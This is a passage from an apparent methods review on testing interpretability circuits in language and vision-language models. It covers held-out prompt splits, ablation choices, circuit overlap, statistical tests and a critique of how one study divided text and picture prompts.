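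The most informative next step is to find a circuit on the new prompts and compare it with the old one. Nainani and colleagues did this for sentences with two or three mentions of the right name. The new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges for the second mention of the right name and another 10 for the third. The model was still using the same heads, and the old circuit had failed because it lacked the added edges. Testing more of the original sentences would not have revealed those edges, because the edges start from the extra mentions of the name, which the original sentences don't contain.

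If each circuit works only on its own prompts, it is more plausible that the model uses two mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues treat this result as their strongest evidence. But two overfitted circuits would also fail on each other's prompts. Researchers can check for this by finding a second circuit from a fresh sample of the original prompts. If that circuit works on the first circuit's test prompts and the circuit from the new variant does not, luck in the discovery sample is unlikely to explain the failure. Using several templates for each variant makes it less likely that a quirk of one template caused it. Searching on both kinds of prompt together is less informative, because a search can merge even two unrelated tasks into one faithful circuit.

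The overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate pieces of text. When the instruction for one task was reworded for Qwen2.5-7B, the old and new circuits had an edge overlap of 75%. Circuits from two halves of the original data had an overlap of 65–70%, and random circuits had less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than resampling the data did.

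In Rai and colleagues' study, the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, below the split-half figure of 0.58. But circuits with low overlap can still transfer. Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" overlapped by only 0.35, yet each scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. The median overlap was also almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55).

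A circuit can also keep the same components while they pass on different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence of the name task, using both name orders and 15 wordings. GPT-2's circuits formed two groups by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups by wording. A researcher would therefore want to hold out name orders for GPT-2 and wordings for Pythia, but would find it hard to know this in advance.

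In GPT-2, the same head copies the answer whichever name comes first, but it uses different signals for each order to find it. In "Paul and Anna were in the kitchen. Paul handed a cup to", earlier heads mark "Anna" as the second item of a pair. If the prompt starts with "Anna and Paul" instead, that cue would point to the wrong name, and the head uses more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues generated these descriptions of the signals with a language model and call them suggestive, but the signals differ whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

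Researchers can test whether signals are interchangeable by moving activations from one template to another. Yao and colleagues replaced their circuit's activations in the original template with activations from sentences of the opposite number. Sufficiency was 84% with activations from the same template and 95% or more with activations from sentences containing a relative clause, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. It fell to 59% with activations from sentences that had nothing between subject and verb.

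Researchers can check whether such tests can detect two mechanisms by trying them on a model known to have two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes six models trained on a task with two routes. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model must find the answer earlier in the prompt or recall it from a memorised list. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples of the same route (a score of 0.999) and not at all between routes (−0.056). By comparison, transfer scores were 0.81 to 0.99 between ordinary prompts that differed in how common their words were.

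The circuits in Rai and colleagues' seven pairs fall between these extremes, although the scores are not on exactly the same scale. The transferred circuits had a faithfulness of 0.39 to 0.96, which suggests that the mechanisms in each pair share many parts.

### Matching the claim to the held-out prompts

Testing a circuit on new prompts from the same generator supports a claim about that generator, for example "these heads choose the name in sentences of this template, with names from this list". Testing with new words extends the claim to other names and objects, and testing with new templates extends it to other wordings. A claim about the whole task also requires tests on variants of the task, and anyone making it should list the variants tested. For example, "the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2" is too broad a description of a circuit that nobody has tested with the names reversed.

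A claim about wordings depends on the number of held-out templates as well as the number of prompts. Suppose true faithfulness varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $T$ held-out templates and $m$ prompts in total, divided equally, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{T} + \frac{0.5^2}{m}}$$

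Four templates with 50 prompts each give a standard error of 0.061. Using ten times as many prompts from the same four templates reduces it only to 0.051, but spreading the original 200 prompts over 20 templates reduces it to 0.042. The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample of the wordings in question, and a researcher who writes them all in one sitting will probably produce a narrower range of wordings.

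Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can have countless templates and models use different circuits for different templates. They propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give each circuit a natural range of prompts, but it could make claims about the circuit impossible to refute, since any prompt on which it fails would belong to another task. Researchers can avoid this by stating the range before the test, in terms that do not depend on the circuit, such as "two names, either order, each sentence in the active voice". Any failure within that range then counts against the circuit, even if the model uses a different mechanism for that prompt.

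Researchers should report the scores for each grade separately and name the worst template or variant. If the circuit fails on a template and they add that template to the discovery subset, they need to test the revised circuit on templates that neither search used.

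## What a high held-out score does not show

A circuit that stays faithful on the evaluation subset, even with new words and new templates, may still not be the model's mechanism for the task. The circuit could combine two mechanisms, the search could have returned a different circuit that works just as well, and the score could depend on how the researcher disabled the rest of the model. Testing on more unseen prompts does not settle any of these doubts.

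### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks in a discovery set for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half the prompts were addition problems, and half came from the box task, which researchers call entity binding. The team again kept the top 5% of edges, this time scored with integrated gradients, and tested the circuit on held-out prompts from each task.

| Discovery prompts | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
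|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. A researcher who believed that all these prompts belonged to one task would have seen nothing wrong, because a random split puts the same mixture into both the discovery and evaluation prompts.

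Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits had the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it was just as faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit was apparently unnecessary, which left room for a second mechanism. With a smaller limit on circuit size, there might not have been room for both mechanisms, and the low score on one of the tasks would have revealed the problem.

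Mixing addition with questions about boxes is an extreme case, because the tasks are obviously different. Milder mixtures within a single task are harder to notice, and the poor transfer between some task variants suggests that they exist. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They compute edge scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, find one circuit per cluster, and test whether each circuit behaves differently on prompts from the other clusters. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, not proof. To keep the evaluation subset independent of discovery, a researcher should form the clusters from discovery prompts alone and only then assign the evaluation prompts to them.

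### Different circuits for one mechanism

A search can also return many different circuits for what is probably a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a team from the Technical University of Darmstadt gave models a copying task in which they had to complete a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The prompts had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare, so any difference between circuits must come from the words or from the search.

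The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The team used three samples of prompts per condition and five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. Each sample had 1,050 discovery prompts, 225 selection prompts and 225 evaluation prompts. The search method, ACDC, patches each edge in turn and removes it if the model's output probabilities barely change. The team set the threshold for removal once per model, on the control condition, so that it could not favour any band.

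By the usual standards, these were good circuits. Each one beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. When the team removed a circuit from the model, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

The circuits also differed between bands, but the band explained very little of the difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from two samples of the same band. In every model, the extra difference between bands was small but statistically reliable, between 0.01 and 0.03.

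To test whether these differences mattered, the team started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found only in one condition's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own condition and by 0.73 on the others, while an equal number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. Edges that specialised in rare words should not help this much with common ones. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the edges shared by all five and a full circuit.

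The team also copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into another prompt, without using any circuit. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The team attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, fit this explanation, since the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the accuracy difference reversed in four of the five models. A researcher who tested a common-word circuit in Pythia-1.4B only on common words would have missed the 20-point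 loss.

As a control, the team ran the same tests on the small two-route models described earlier. Seven of the ten models they trained learned both routes, and six of those passed a check that did not involve circuits. In these six, ablating the attention heads above the first layer damaged only the route that looks back in the prompt, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only the memorised route. Circuits for the same route had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different routes, and the edges specific to one route did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the two are well separated. They might still miss a finer division in Pythia, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once.

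The removal results do not show that any of the 75 circuits is unique, because circuits for the same model share a core, and removing any one of them removes that core. The team recommends running the search at least three times on separate samples and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

### Testing edges or whole components

The same study measured how much the score depends on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the circuit includes two of those edges, the source-level test keeps all 200.

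The core shared by all five conditions was more accurate under source-level testing, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rose from 12% to about 97%. Both tests used the same held-out prompts, so no way of splitting the prompts could have revealed the difference.

The 85-point figure needs care because the shared core is an incomplete circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% accuracy at the edge level, so a more lenient test could add at most 12 points. More importantly, a source-level test can barely distinguish a working circuit from one that has lost most of its function.

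Source-level testing is reasonable for a claim about components, such as "these heads are enough for the task", but too lenient for a claim about edges. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as the researcher states it, with edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation if the circuit is defined at particular token positions. Wang and colleagues described the GPT-2 name circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads.

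### The choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced the activations of heads outside it with averages taken separately at each token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the score rose to a median well over 100% in the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. Scores were lower when they used activations from single counterfactual prompts instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions. Averaging over more prompts raised the score.

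Setting a component's activations to zero removes everything it contributes, while replacing them with their average across prompts removes only what varies between prompts. In the name task, every prompt calls for a name, so the average activations still contain that information and the circuit only has to supply the correct name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name comes next.

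Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge does not belong in the circuit under that test, but it does belong if the test replaces the activation with zeros, because the model then loses the positions. Earlier work counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched using activations from other prompts, and concluded that three search methods were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues used the same edge ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

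In larger models, the choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit works at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes small circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function, which were found and tested with counterfactual activations. With average activations instead, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both had an accuracy of 0.00, while the one for Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the type of ablation as more edges are ablated, which would make the smallest circuits the most fragile.

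A score of zero under a second ablation does not prove that a circuit is wrong, because replacing thousands of activations with their averages may put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends this replacement by arguing that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so a high score is still good evidence.

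However, unnatural states sometimes help. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit of attention heads with heads whose importance scores were close to zero. On several languages, the low-scoring heads preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy than the circuit did when all other heads were set to zero. Yet removing the low-scoring heads from the intact model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removed interference.

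A researcher should therefore choose the main ablation before looking at the evaluation scores and report at least one other as a check.

### Ablations that cancel one another

The usual test disables everything outside the circuit at once, so two large errors can cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of components that push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both leaves it unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

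The model from the first worked example has a logit difference of 4.0 when intact and −2.0 when fully ablated. Suppose the only components outside the circuit that affect this difference are head X, which adds 1.5, and head Y, which subtracts 1.5.

| Ablated outside the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| X but not Y | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Y but not X | 5.5 | 1.25 |

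The standard test gives only the first row, where the circuit looks perfect. A search that rewards small circuits with high scores favors leaving out both heads.

Testing on held-out prompts reveals this error only if heads X and Y cancel each other out by chance on the discovery prompts. Their effects will then not balance on new prompts, and the evaluation score will move away from 1. But if both heads respond to the same feature and cancel each other out on every prompt, faithfulness will be 1.00 on any number of unseen prompts.

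The remedy is a stricter test of the parts outside the circuit. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that if these parts play no role, ablating them fully or partly, in any combination, should not change the result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds this condition into its definition of an unimportant part. Both studies divide up a model's weights instead of its heads and neurons, but the same reasoning applies to circuits.

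Nobody can test every combination, since 100 components have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets. Bushnaq and colleagues sample combinations at random and also use an adversary, which searches by optimisation for the partial ablation that changes the output most. In a language model with 67 million parameters, random ablations of the unimportant parts raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Under adversarial search, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They had trained their decomposition to withstand such attacks, and they do not think complete robustness would be desirable, so it is unclear how strong an adversary a good circuit should withstand.

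Testing random subsets is more practical for most circuits. A researcher could ablate a random half of the components outside the circuit, score the result on the evaluation prompts, and repeat this 100 times with a new random half each time. The spread of the scores matters more than their mean. In the example, a random draw is as likely to ablate X alone as Y alone, so the mean would still be 1.00 even though some draws would score 0.75 and others 1.25.

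### Removing the circuit

Researchers can also disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result on the same scale as faithfulness and calls the score completeness. The ideal value is 0, because a model without the circuit should do no better than a fully ablated one. If the model in the example still had a logit difference of 2.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness would be (2.2 + 2.0) / 6.0 = 0.70, meaning that most of the behaviour would have survived, however faithful the circuit was on its own.

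This can happen because the model has backup components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that later components adjust when an earlier one is removed, so removal can understate how much the earlier one normally does. Searches that ablate one component at a time also tend to miss the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify the known backup heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by single ablations scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's own ranking, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored 0.94 to 0.97.

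*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers a simple test for backups outside the circuit. The researcher ablates the same component twice, once in the circuit running alone and once in the full model. If the ablation does clear damage in the circuit but almost none in the full model, something outside the circuit is probably doing the same job as the component.

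Removing any large set of components does some harm to performance, so the test also needs a control that removes the same number at random. For the name task in *Circuit Condensation*, removing the circuit's edges reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while removing an equal number of random edges left it at 0.98.

Removing a circuit can do more harm on held-out prompts than removing random components simply because every task needs the circuit's components. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 discovery prompts per task, and tested the effect of removing them on 200 held-out prompts. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with circuits found by integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points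 more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. The name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on that task. A removal test should therefore include the circuits of other tasks as well as random sets. The other tasks should be similar in difficulty and format, or the comparison will be too easy.

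### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these checks into formal tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a given prompt. The probability has to be within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
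- **Minimality:** every edge matters more than an edge from a random path that the researcher adds to the circuit for comparison.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and to four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
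| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test, although they are among the most studied in the field. They were also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

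Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes unless the test detects a difference, so passing is easier with a small evaluation subset. With 58 prompts, a circuit could outscore the full model on 70% and still pass the equivalence test at the usual 5% level. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was far overconfident on half the prompts and far underconfident on the other half would pass.

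In a more flexible test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones made of paths from the model's input to its output. Random circuits of equal size are easy to beat, so the team also tried larger ones. The name and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The other two beat random circuits containing 30%. A basic version of this test needs only 29 random circuits. If a circuit beats all 29, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would beat at least 90% of such circuits, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05.

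Disabling any of the four circuits did more damage than disabling random edges from the rest of the model. But when activations were replaced with those from a counterfactual prompt, disabling the name or greater-than circuit also did more damage than disabling the entire model. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation makes the model process the counterfactual prompt, whereas replacing only some of them mixes two prompts into a state that neither would produce. Shi and colleagues conclude that disabling a circuit is not enough by itself to judge it.

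### Whether prediction is enough

One could object that accurate prediction on unseen prompts is enough to support a circuit claim. Scientists judge theories by their predictions and do not require a good theory to be the only possible one. If a circuit reproduces the model's answers on prompts not used to find it, asking whether it is "really" the mechanism may add nothing testable.

A high held-out score is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants a small network that matches a large one at addition needs only a good score on the kind of prompts the small network will receive. And if dozens of circuits work equally well, there may be no single true circuit, and it is better to report the edges they share.

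Researchers can run a model to get its answers, so they mostly want a circuit to tell them what will happen if they change the model, for example whether editing certain heads will alter one behaviour and leave the others alone. Held-out faithfulness tests only one change, disabling everything outside the circuit at once. The circuit that omits heads X and Y implies that ablating X alone would do nothing, but it would lower the logit difference by 1.5. Someone who took a component-level circuit from Li and Subramani's study to be a mechanism for addition would expect the other tasks to be unaffected by its removal, but removing it impairs them too.

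A high faithfulness score on held-out prompts supports only the claim that the circuit is sufficient for prompts of that kind under the ablation used. If a circuit is to be judged by its predictions on unseen prompts, then calling it the mechanism for the task requires more tests. Researchers also need to predict the effects of removing the circuit, disabling parts of it and restoring parts of the rest of the model, and check those predictions on the evaluation subset.

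## How vision-language studies have divided their prompts

A vision-language study can have two sets of prompts to divide into discovery and evaluation prompts, rather than the one set used for a text task, because the same items may appear both as text and as pictures. Nikankin and colleagues used a text set and a picture set for each of their five tasks, and compared the circuits they found on the two sets.

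### Five tasks as text and as pictures

Every prompt in the study has a data part and a query part. In a text prompt for the counting task, the data part is a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and the query is how many times "tree" occurs. In the picture version, an image of the objects replaces the list and the query stays almost the same.

Nikankin and colleagues made the two versions differently for each task. For counting, they picked seven objects of up to four kinds and had an image generator make a picture of them. They checked the pictures by hand and dropped those with the wrong number of objects. For arithmetic, the picture shows the calculation in black on white. The pictures for the colour task come from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, and the text describes those scenes. For the mood task, ChatGPT wrote 120 scene descriptions for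 each of three moods, and an image generator illustrated them. The fact task pairs names with photographs of people and landmarks, but they removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

The table gives the number of prompts that remained for each model.

| Task | Text: Qwen2 | Text: Pixtral | Text: Gemma-3 | Pictures: Qwen2 | Pictures: Pixtral | Pictures: Gemma-3 |
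|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1,524 | 1,524 | 1,524 | 383 | 334 | 383 |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colour by position | 1,865 | 472 | 1,865 | 1,925 | 497 | 1,925 |
| Facts | 416 | 454 | 453 | 1,265 | 1,265 | 1,265 |
| Mood | 232 | 237 | 222 | 245 | 245 | 245 |

Nikankin and colleagues describe the dataset on their project page as pairs of aligned text and picture prompts, but it has unequal numbers of each, so many prompts have no partner. In the fact task, a name had to fit a template of exactly five tokens, and most names did not fit. At most about a third of that task's 1,265 photographs can have a text counterpart. In the counting task, at most a quarter of the text prompts can have a matching picture.

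They required each model to do clearly better than chance on a task, but apparently kept the prompts it got wrong. Pixtral answered 26% of the arithmetic prompts correctly as text and 23% as pictures, yet all 1,000 prompts of each kind were kept. Its arithmetic circuits therefore describe what the model does on prompts it mostly answers incorrectly.

### The 75/25 split

Each evaluation subset contains 25% of a task's text or picture prompts, from about 55 for mood as text in Gemma-3 to about 480 for colours as pictures. The earlier example of a faithfulness score's precision used 58 prompts, the size of Qwen2's evaluation subset for mood as text.

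Nikankin and colleagues used a stratified split, so each answer makes up the same share of both subsets. Otherwise, a subset of 58 prompts could easily contain many more happy scenes than sad ones, which would make a head that promotes the word "happy" for every scene look better or worse than it is. In the fact task, stratifying by answer also balances the three kinds of question, because their answers (sports, countries and instruments) don't overlap. It doesn't balance anything else, such as which objects a scene contains.

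Arithmetic is harder to stratify because it has so many possible answers, and an answer that occurs only once among 1,000 prompts can't be in both subsets. The study scores only the first digit of each answer, so Nikankin and colleagues may have balanced first digits instead, but they don't say.

In the fact task, the random counterfactual always has the same question as the original prompt, so a question about an athlete's sport is never paired with one about a landmark's country. Nikankin and colleagues don't say whether the counterfactuals for evaluation prompts came only from the evaluation subset. If they were drawn from all the prompts, some of the activations used in the test came from prompts that had also been used to find the circuit.

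The paper also does not state whether both members of an analogous pair are assigned to the same subset. The procedure it describes does not ensure this, so a scene could help to find the text circuit and then reappear as a picture in the evaluation subset. Anyone building on the split should check both points in the released code.

### Circuit sizes and faithfulness

The table gives the size of each circuit, as a percentage of the model's components, followed by its faithfulness.

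| Task | Qwen2 text | Qwen2 pictures | Pixtral text | Pixtral pictures | Gemma-3 text | Gemma-3 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5%; 0.829 | 8%; 0.820 | 7%; 0.814 | 20%; 0.827 | 5%; 0.880 | 20%; 0.897 |
| Arithmetic | 1%; 0.860 | 3%; 0.819 | 6%; 0.826 | 7%; 0.803 | 2%; 0.809 | 5%; 0.839 |
| Colour by position | 2%; 0.836 | 8%; 0.812 | 5%; 0.824 | 20%; 0.841 | 2%; 0.828 | 7%; 0.813 |
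| Facts | 2%; 0.826 | 8%; 0.827 | 5%; 0.807 | 20%; 0.946 | 5%; 0.823 | 20%; 0.928 |
| Mood | 2%; 0.882 | 10%; 0.804 | 20%; 0.924 | 20%; 0.807 | 10%; 0.853 | 20%; 0.821 |

All 30 circuits have a faithfulness between 0.80 and 0.95, and 19 are between 0.80 and 0.83. Because Nikankin and colleagues applied the 80% threshold on the evaluation subset, the circuits' sizes are more informative than their faithfulness scores. The picture circuit is larger than the text circuit in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the two are the same size in the other.

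The circuit sizes are less exact than they look. The study describes a search over every whole percentage, but eight circuits have exactly 20% of the components and none has between 11% and 19%, which would be unlikely if the search had tried all those sizes. It probably jumped from 10% to 20%, which would also explain why the three highest scores all belong to 20% circuits. If so, some of these circuits could be much smaller and still pass. The sizes in the table average 5% for text and 13% for pictures, slightly less than the 7% and 15% given in the body of the paper.

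The number of discovery prompts could also affect circuit size, since a circuit built from a noisier ranking may need more components to reach the threshold. This could partly explain the large picture circuits for counting, which came from about a quarter as many prompts as the text circuits. But it can't be the main reason picture circuits are larger, because in the fact task the picture prompts outnumber the text prompts by almost three to one, and the picture circuits are still about four times as large.

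### Overlap between text and picture circuits

To compare the two circuits for a task, Nikankin and colleagues divided each into three sub-circuits by token position. The data sub-circuit covers the image or the text that replaces it, the query sub-circuit covers the question, and the generation sub-circuit covers the last token, where the model produces its answer. The question is nearly identical in both versions, so they could match its positions one to one. Image patches have no matching words, so for the data sub-circuits they compared only which heads and neurons were present, regardless of position.

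They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, computed separately for heads and neurons and then averaged. Large circuits share some components by chance, so they subtracted the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{J_{\text{circuits}} - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if two query sub-circuits have an index of 0.15 and random ones have 0.03, the normalised overlap is 0.12 / 0.97, or about 12%. The study found average overlaps of about 12% at the query positions, 38% at the last token and close to zero at the data positions.

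Low overlap between text and picture circuits is meaningful only if two text circuits for the same task would overlap much more, and the study doesn't report that comparison. Its baseline is random components, and any real circuit should overlap more than those do. In language models, circuits from two samples of the same prompts often have an overlap index of 0.4 to 0.6. The 12% overlap at the query positions is well below this range, so the picture and text circuits probably differ there. The 38% at the last token is less clear evidence of a difference, especially for the mood task, which has fewer than 200 discovery prompts in each version.

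A difference in size between two sub-circuits also limits how high the index can be. If one has 100 components and the other has 400, the index can't exceed 0.25, even when the larger contains all of the smaller. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't correct for this. Picture circuits are usually larger, so part of the low overlap may come from the difference in size alone.

### Swapping sub-circuits

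Two sets of components can do the same job without sharing any members. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by moving a sub-circuit from one circuit into the other. For the query positions, the test works as follows:

1. Take the text circuit and remove its query sub-circuit.
2. Insert the query sub-circuit of the picture circuit, with each component moved to the matching position in the text prompt.
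3. Run text prompts through this hybrid, ablate everything outside it, and measure faithfulness.
4. Do the same in reverse, with the text circuit's query sub-circuit inside the picture circuit, and test it on picture prompts.
5. Average the two scores.

With $c$ for a circuit, $L$ for text, $V$ for pictures, and $D$, $Q$ and $G$ for the data, query and generation positions, the average is

$$F_{\text{swap}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[F\!\left(c_L^{D} \cup c_{V\to L}^{Q} \cup c_L^{G},\, T_L\right) + F\!\left(c_V^{D} \cup c_{L\to V}^{Q} \cup c_V^{G},\, T_V\right)\right]$$

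Here $F$ is faithfulness, $T_L$ and $T_V$ are the text and picture versions of the task, and the arrows mark components moved to the positions of the other version. The final step rescales this average so that 0 means the swap does no better than inserting the same number of random components, and 1 means it does as well as the original circuits.

Suppose the original circuits have an average faithfulness of 0.83, the hybrids 0.78, and circuits with random query components 0.35. The score would be (0.78 − 0.35) / (0.83 − 0.35), or about 0.90, meaning that the swap preserved about 90% of what the query sub-circuit contributes beyond random components.

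The hybrids remained almost as faithful as the original circuits at the query positions and the last token, but at the data positions their faithfulness fell to the level of random components in all five tasks. Nikankin and colleagues had no way to match words to patches, so for the data swap they let each inserted component act at every data position. Misplaced components are therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to process pictures and text, but processes the question and produces the answer in functionally equivalent ways.

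The successful swaps are good evidence that the query and answer components are interchangeable, because the search for the inserted components used only prompts in the other modality. They are weaker evidence for the study's claim that text and pictures have separate circuits with the same function, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed that in language models, two searches on the same task can return circuits that overlap little and work equally well. Swapping sub-circuits between two text circuits found on different samples would show how much of the pattern is due to the difference between text and pictures.

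The scale also becomes unstable when a sub-circuit has little effect on faithfulness. If random query components in the example gave a faithfulness of 0.79 instead of 0.35, the hybrids' faithfulness of 0.78 would produce a score of −0.25, although they had lost only 0.05. Reporting the raw scores and the two directions separately would let readers recognise such cases.

### Choosing layers for back-patching

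Nikankin and colleagues also used their findings to make the models more accurate on pictures. In later layers, the activations at image positions come to resemble those of the matching text, but by then the model has moved most of the information elsewhere. In a method called back-patching, the researchers recorded the image activations in a late layer, then ran the prompt again and inserted them into an earlier layer. This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

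The size of the gain depends on which layers are used. For each model and task, the researchers tried many pairs of source and destination layers, with windows of one, three or five layers, and kept the best. In a model with 28 layers, the ranges they describe allow up to 585 settings. They must have searched more widely than that, because several of the chosen settings lie outside those ranges. In Qwen2, for instance, the chosen sources include layer 11 and the destinations include layer 15, although all sources are supposed to come from the upper half of the model and all destinations from the lower half.

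They name no separate prompts for choosing the layers, so the reported gains are probably the best scores on the same prompts used to choose them. Some of the gain would then be luck. Suppose a setting has no real effect but changes 10% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse. With 245 pictures, its measured gain would have a standard error of 2.0 points, and the best of 20 independent settings would show a gain of about 3.8 points. With 1,925 pictures, the best gain would be about 1.3 points. The real settings are far more numerous but also very similar to one another, so 20 is only a rough guess at the equivalent number of independent settings.

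By this measure, the gain of 2.1 points for Qwen2 on the mood task could easily be luck, but the 17.8 points for Pixtral on the same task could not. Another test used 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and found gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points. The researchers apparently chose the layers on those same questions, since they say they stopped at 3,000 because of the resources needed to explore settings. But with so many questions, luck would add only about 1 point under the same assumptions, so most of the gain is probably real.

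They also applied back-patching to text prompts, to check whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement. Accuracy improved more on image prompts than on text prompts in about 79% of cases. This comparison covers all layer pairs, not only the best, so it avoids the selection problem. However, text accuracy was already above 97% in several tasks, so it had little room to improve.

### What changes a ranking of visual heads

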